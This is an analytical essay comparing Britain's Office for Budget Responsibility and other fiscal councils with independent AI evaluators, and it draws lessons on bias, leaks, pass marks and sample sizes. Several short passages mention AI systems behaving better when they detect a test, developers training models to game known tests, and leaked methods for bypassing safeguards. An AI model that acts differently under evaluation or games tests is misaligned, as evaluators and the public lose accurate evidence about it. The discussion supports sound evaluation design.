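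The evidence on borrowing costs is harder to interpret. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites research suggesting that effective budget rules with a watchdog to monitor them cut a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, which it converts to £37 billion to £55 billion a year for Britain. The estimate combines the effects of the rules and the watchdog. The annual figure also applies the lower interest rate to all public debt at once, although the government would save only as it took on new debt or refinanced old debt.

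Alonso and colleagues report a smaller effect from a narrower change, the adoption of rules that set out in advance what a government must do after a breach. The extra interest that adopting countries paid over safer borrowers fell by about 0.3 percentage points after six months and 0.75 after a year, compared with a weighted average of similar countries. This is evidence for automatic corrections, which a country could adopt without a council. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso-Albarran and colleagues, 2025) concludes that councils reinforce compliance with rules, but nobody in this group has estimated a council's separate effect on borrowing costs.

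### Whether prudent governments choose strong watchdogs

Suppose a new finance minister wants honest figures. She sets up a fiscal council, and in the same month she tells her officials to stop inflating their revenue forecasts. The forecasts improve and the council gets the credit, though they would have improved without it. Beetsma and colleagues controlled for countries' permanent characteristics, but this solves the selection problem only for countries that have always been careful, not for those that become careful when they create a council.

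Selection can also make councils look worse than they are. After the 2008 crisis, some of the countries under the most pressure to create a council had the most unstable budgets, so their forecasts might have missed badly whatever the council did.

Economists usually deal with this by looking for something that pushes countries to create councils but doesn't otherwise affect their forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues found nothing suitable. European law offers a partial substitute, because from 2011 it made reluctant governments hand the monitoring of their budget rules to independent bodies. Beetsma and colleagues compared these imposed councils with home-grown ones, but had too few of either to get a reliable answer. They also warn that a government monitored by a council might meet its targets through creative accounting, which would count as success in their data.

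Fiscal councils probably improve budget forecasts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The effect of AI evaluators will be similarly hard to measure. If developers that invite METR to evaluate them have fewer accidents, the reason may be that careful developers are more likely to invite it. A compulsory scheme gives better evidence because it includes unwilling developers, although Illinois's audits will cover only a handful of companies.

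### The OBR and its forecast errors

Before 2010, Britain's official forecasts formally belonged to the chancellor, the finance minister. Curtice and colleagues note that people suspected the Treasury of starting from the borrowing figure it wanted and adjusting the forecast to fit. George Osborne set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) that year to take the forecasts out of ministers' hands, and a 2011 Act put it into law. In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024), Robert Chote, the OBR's first full-time chair, recalls asking two former Treasury officials whether to apply. One encouraged him, but the other thought the OBR was probably a ruse to let the chancellor dodge responsibility for a bad policy, and that the job would ruin Chote's reputation.

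The OBR forecasts the economy and public finances five years ahead, judges whether the government is on course to meet its own borrowing and debt targets, scrutinises how much each measure will cost or raise, and reports on long-term risks. Parliament barred it from recommending policies, assessing alternatives such as the opposition's plans, or commenting on the merits of a measure. The OBR's fiscal forecasts are the government's official ones, so when they are wrong, the government's budget is wrong too. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) notes that only the Belgian and Dutch bodies have the same responsibility for their national governments' forecasts.

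The OBR has often been wrong, as all forecasters are. Its best-known mistake concerned productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. For years after 2010 it expected productivity growth to return to its rate before the financial crisis, which didn't happen. The Bank of England made much the same mistake. The errors mostly made the public finances look healthier, even though the forecasters had no obvious wish to please anyone. Independence removes that one cause of optimism, but forecasters can still be too optimistic for other reasons.

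The law requires the OBR to publish a Forecast Evaluation Report each year explaining why its forecasts differed from what happened, a Treasury minister told the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026). Readers can therefore see whether a miss came from a bad assumption, an unforeseeable shock or a later change in policy. The forecast itself can prompt such a change. Chote quotes Sir Alec Cairncross, a senior government economist, who said in 1969 that an official forecast "becomes in the act of publication a plan". If the OBR forecasts a large deficit and the chancellor raises taxes in response, the forecast will look wrong because the tax rise reduced the deficit.

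### A budget without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under Liz Truss, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. He published no OBR forecast with them, though the OBR had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. The Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop a collapse that threatened pension funds. Truss said she would resign less than a month after Kwarteng's announcement.

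Curtice and colleagues think this strongly supports the evidence that watchdogs lower borrowing costs. It is consistent with that evidence, since investors who see a government hide its figures may reasonably assume the worst. But the tax cuts were large, interest rates were already rising around the world, and pension funds that had borrowed to invest had to sell bonds as prices fell, which drove prices down further. Nobody can say how much of the damage an OBR forecast would have prevented, and an honest one might also have alarmed investors.

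Ignoring the OBR hurt the government more than it hurt the OBR, and it showed people who had never heard of the OBR why it mattered. The next Labour government passed the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which requires the Treasury to ask for an OBR assessment before announcing measures worth at least 1% of national income, apart from temporary emergency measures. If a chancellor goes ahead without one, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own assessment as soon as it can. A government can still announce a reckless budget under the Act, but it is much harder to do so without published figures.

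An AI developer that skipped an outside evaluation would be unlikely to suffer in the same way. The missing forecast was alarming because chancellors had published one with every budget for 12 years. A missing AI evaluation would cause similar alarm only if evaluations were already routinely published with every major release. Bondholders could also sell within minutes, whereas a hospital with a three-year contract can't drop its AI system when an expected report doesn't appear.

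### The report that came out early

On 26 November 2025, people found and opened the OBR's full report on that day's Budget before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, started her speech. The OBR blames a misconfiguration of its website, which left the document without proper protection. Five days later, the OBR wrote in its incident report that the failure had "inflicted heavy damage" on its reputation, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day. Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025) reproduces part of the incident report.

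The OBR lost its chair over web security, though nobody had found a bias or a wrong number. Nobody had lost a job over its years of missed productivity forecasts. It is easier for the public to understand that a secret document got out than to judge a five-year forecast, and people may take a visible mistake as a sign of the quality of the work they can't see.

The OBR handled the aftermath well. Its non-executive members, who don't write the forecasts, led a quick investigation, and the National Cyber Security Centre then examined earlier publications. In June 2026 the OBR reported on its progress with the recommendations, and its *Headline news* (2026) summarises the changes. Curtice and colleagues see limited resources as part of the background. The Belgian forecaster has about twice the OBR's staff and the Dutch one about three times, and the OBR has to negotiate its budget out of the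 Treasury's own allocation.

One of the repairs slightly reduces the OBR's independence. On the security centre's advice, the Treasury now publishes the OBR's market-sensitive reports on the government's website. This is safer, but it makes the OBR depend on the Treasury to release those reports, which would matter in a serious dispute between them. The Treasury also took more than six months to nominate a new chair, and MPs approved Jonathan Haskel only in July 2026.

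A leak from an AI evaluator could do far more harm than spoiling a speech. If the evaluator leaked a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, people could use it the same day. Evaluators therefore need to pay for security before anything leaks, which is hard to explain to donors who want to fund research.

### When a forecast decides too much

In spring 2025 Reeves cut £14 billion to stay within her budget rules. According to City AM's *OBR chair*, this left a margin of £9.9 billion, and Hughes told MPs that such a small margin left policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in the forecast. Britain's government spends well over £1 trillion a year, so an error of less than 1% would wipe out the margin, and no forecaster is that accurate five years ahead.

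Dan Davies argues in *headroom on the headroom* (2026) that this has made British budgets worse since 2010. The forecast moves every six months, partly at random, leaving the chancellor with a "war chest" or a "black hole". Day-to-day spending is hard to cut quickly, so chancellors adjust investment instead, and stopping and starting investment wastes money. Davies's before-and-after comparison is weak, because the years since 2010 also brought Brexit, a pandemic and an energy crisis. The mechanism he describes is more convincing, and it doesn't require the OBR to be biased or even unusually inaccurate.

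A watchdog's methods can also shape policy. Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025) summarises evidence to a House of Lords committee from two economists, Ben Zaranko and Helen Miller. Zaranko said that the emphasis on OBR scores favours policies with measurable effects over smaller or more innovative reforms. Miller said that officials spend too much time gaming the scores. AI developers already train their models to do well on well-known tests, so an influential evaluator should expect them to train for its tests too.

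Politicians on both sides have turned these complaints into attacks on the OBR itself. Truss has blamed it, along with other economic institutions, for the failure of her plans. The Labour MP Louise Haigh has called for looser budget rules that take account of the longer-term benefits of investment. In April 2026 a Lords committee said it was misguided to claim that the OBR polices government policy (Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*). The committee sees the OBR as a referee for rules that the government wrote, and thinks the government may disagree with its assessment.

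That is right about the law, but ministers who openly disagreed with the OBR would remember what happened in 2022. The OBR's influence comes partly from its reputation and partly from chancellors who leave themselves no margin. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee, blames the chancellors. A larger margin would help even if forecasts did not improve.

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry in December 2025, after Hughes resigned. In its report, *Don't shoot the messenger*, published in September 2026, the committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. It asked the OBR to add a ten-year forecast so that governments could show when an investment might pay off, but the fiscal rules would still depend on the five-year forecast. Two senior OBR members had warned that a ten-year horizon would make the OBR's report less credible, according to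 City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change*. The extra forecast may improve debate about investment, but it would not fix the problem of thin margins.

AI evaluators could easily recreate that problem with a pass mark. Suppose a law lets benefits offices use an AI system only if it handles at least 95% of 200 test cases correctly. A system whose true accuracy is 95.5% would fail about 29% of the time by chance. One whose true accuracy is 94% would pass about a third of the time, and a developer allowed three attempts would have roughly a 70% chance of passing at least once. The evaluator should publish the margin of error, count every attempt, and test borderline systems on more cases.

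### How long a record has to be

The chair of the Lords Economic Affairs Committee asked Chote and a former colleague what measure would show whether the OBR had succeeded. Forecast bias is an obvious candidate, but a single watchdog produces too few forecasts to measure it well.

Suppose a watchdog's yearly growth forecasts are 0.5 points too high on average, and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the usual convention, an analyst accepts a 5% risk of reporting a bias that doesn't exist (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the forecasts needed:

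n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5 ÷ 0.5)² = 8.4² ≈ 71

That means 71 years of forecasts. With 16 years, about as many as the OBR has had time to forecast, the analyst could reliably detect only a bias of about 1.05 points or more. Publishing twice a year doesn't help much, because two forecasts of the same year share most of their errors. Economists therefore pool forecasts from many countries, though one pandemic can throw them all off at once.

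An AI evaluator can build up evidence faster. Suppose it passes 90% of the cases it examines, while an independent checker applying the same standard to similar cases passes 80%. To detect that gap with the same 5% and 80%, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196 cases.

If an expert needs half an hour per case, that is 98 hours of work for each side. Having both judge the same cases would take less work. If 12% of the cases are passed only by the evaluator and 2% only by the checker, about 108 shared cases would be enough, because chance differences between two sets of cases would no longer affect the comparison. Both sides would also have seen the disputed cases, so they could find out who was right, including whether the checker is too strict.

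These figures assume that each case adds fresh information. But evaluators often write one scenario and vary the details, and a system that fails one version tends to fail the others. If each scenario has ten versions and their results have a correlation of 0.3, a comparison using separate samples would need 3.7 times as many cases on each side, or about 725. An evaluator that reports thousands of test cases may therefore have far less evidence than it seems to, so it should also report the number of distinct scenarios.

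### Publishing errors and inviting review

Under the OECD's seventh principle, a watchdog should be as open as possible about its work, including its data and methods. An AI evaluator can publish its secret questions once it retires them. It can also list what it got wrong, as the OBR does every year.

An evaluator can list its errors only if it has made claims that could prove false. One such claim is "In this office, the system will wrongly refuse between 5% and 8% of eligible claimants over the next six months." "The system performed well" is too vague to test. If the evaluator says it is 80% confident in each range it predicts, about 80% of the results should fall inside their ranges. Readers should also check how wide the ranges are, since a prediction of between 0% and 100% is always right.

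The evaluator's record should include each original prediction, its date, the version tested and any later change. If a vendor fixes a fault because of the evaluator's warning, the low error rate that follows should not count against the evaluator. Companies could abuse this by claiming a fix for every failed prediction, so the evaluator should retest the old version where it still can.

Evaluators should put corrections at the top of the original report and list any other findings that relied on the same mistake. When METR roughly halved its estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5.4 could complete, readers learned that the first method was flawed and that METR checks its work. An evaluator that never corrects anything has probably stopped looking for mistakes.

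Outside checks can find problems that an evaluator doesn't want to look for. The back-checks in Gujarat did this for single measurements. Under the OECD's ninth principle, watchdogs should arrange for experts at home or abroad to review their work as a whole. British law requires an outside review of the OBR at least once every five years. The third was published in February 2025, nine months after the OBR commissioned it (Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025)). Canada's budget officer got his outside review from the OECD.

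The OBR's own non-executives appoint its reviewer, which is tolerable because the UK has many other economists who are keen to find mistakes. In AI evaluation, the obvious reviewers are the evaluator's friends, former colleagues or rivals for the same grants. A specialist in medical trials or survey statistics would know less about language models but could still judge whether a sample was large enough or a conclusion went beyond the data. The reviewer could also check the answers in a random sample of the evaluator's AEF-1 checklists. Five years between reviews is too long in this field, so a small review every year would be better.

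### Where a good record stops helping

By the time anyone knows how a system's decisions turned out, the developer may have replaced the system twice. The evaluator's record is then weak evidence about the current model, but it can still show whether the evaluator's methods tend to predict what happens in use, provided those methods stay similar enough to compare. To keep them comparable, an evaluator can leave a small core of tests unchanged and secret for several years while replacing the rest, though even the core will become less useful over time.

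Repeat tests also miss errors that both testers share. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, an evaluator and a checker will get the same flattering result, and their agreement will make it look reliable. Testing more cases would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. The best remedy is to compare the test results with a random sample of decisions from ordinary use, chosen afterwards so that nothing marks them as a test at the time. That again depends on access to the user organisation's records.

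Rare disasters are even harder to assess. If a system causes no serious harm in 196 cases, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 cases without serious harm. Beetsma and colleagues noted in 2018 that the newer fiscal councils had not yet faced a full-blown crisis, so their good results came from fairly calm years. Similarly, an AI evaluator's excellent record on benefit claims shows very little about whether it would recognise a model capable of catastrophe.
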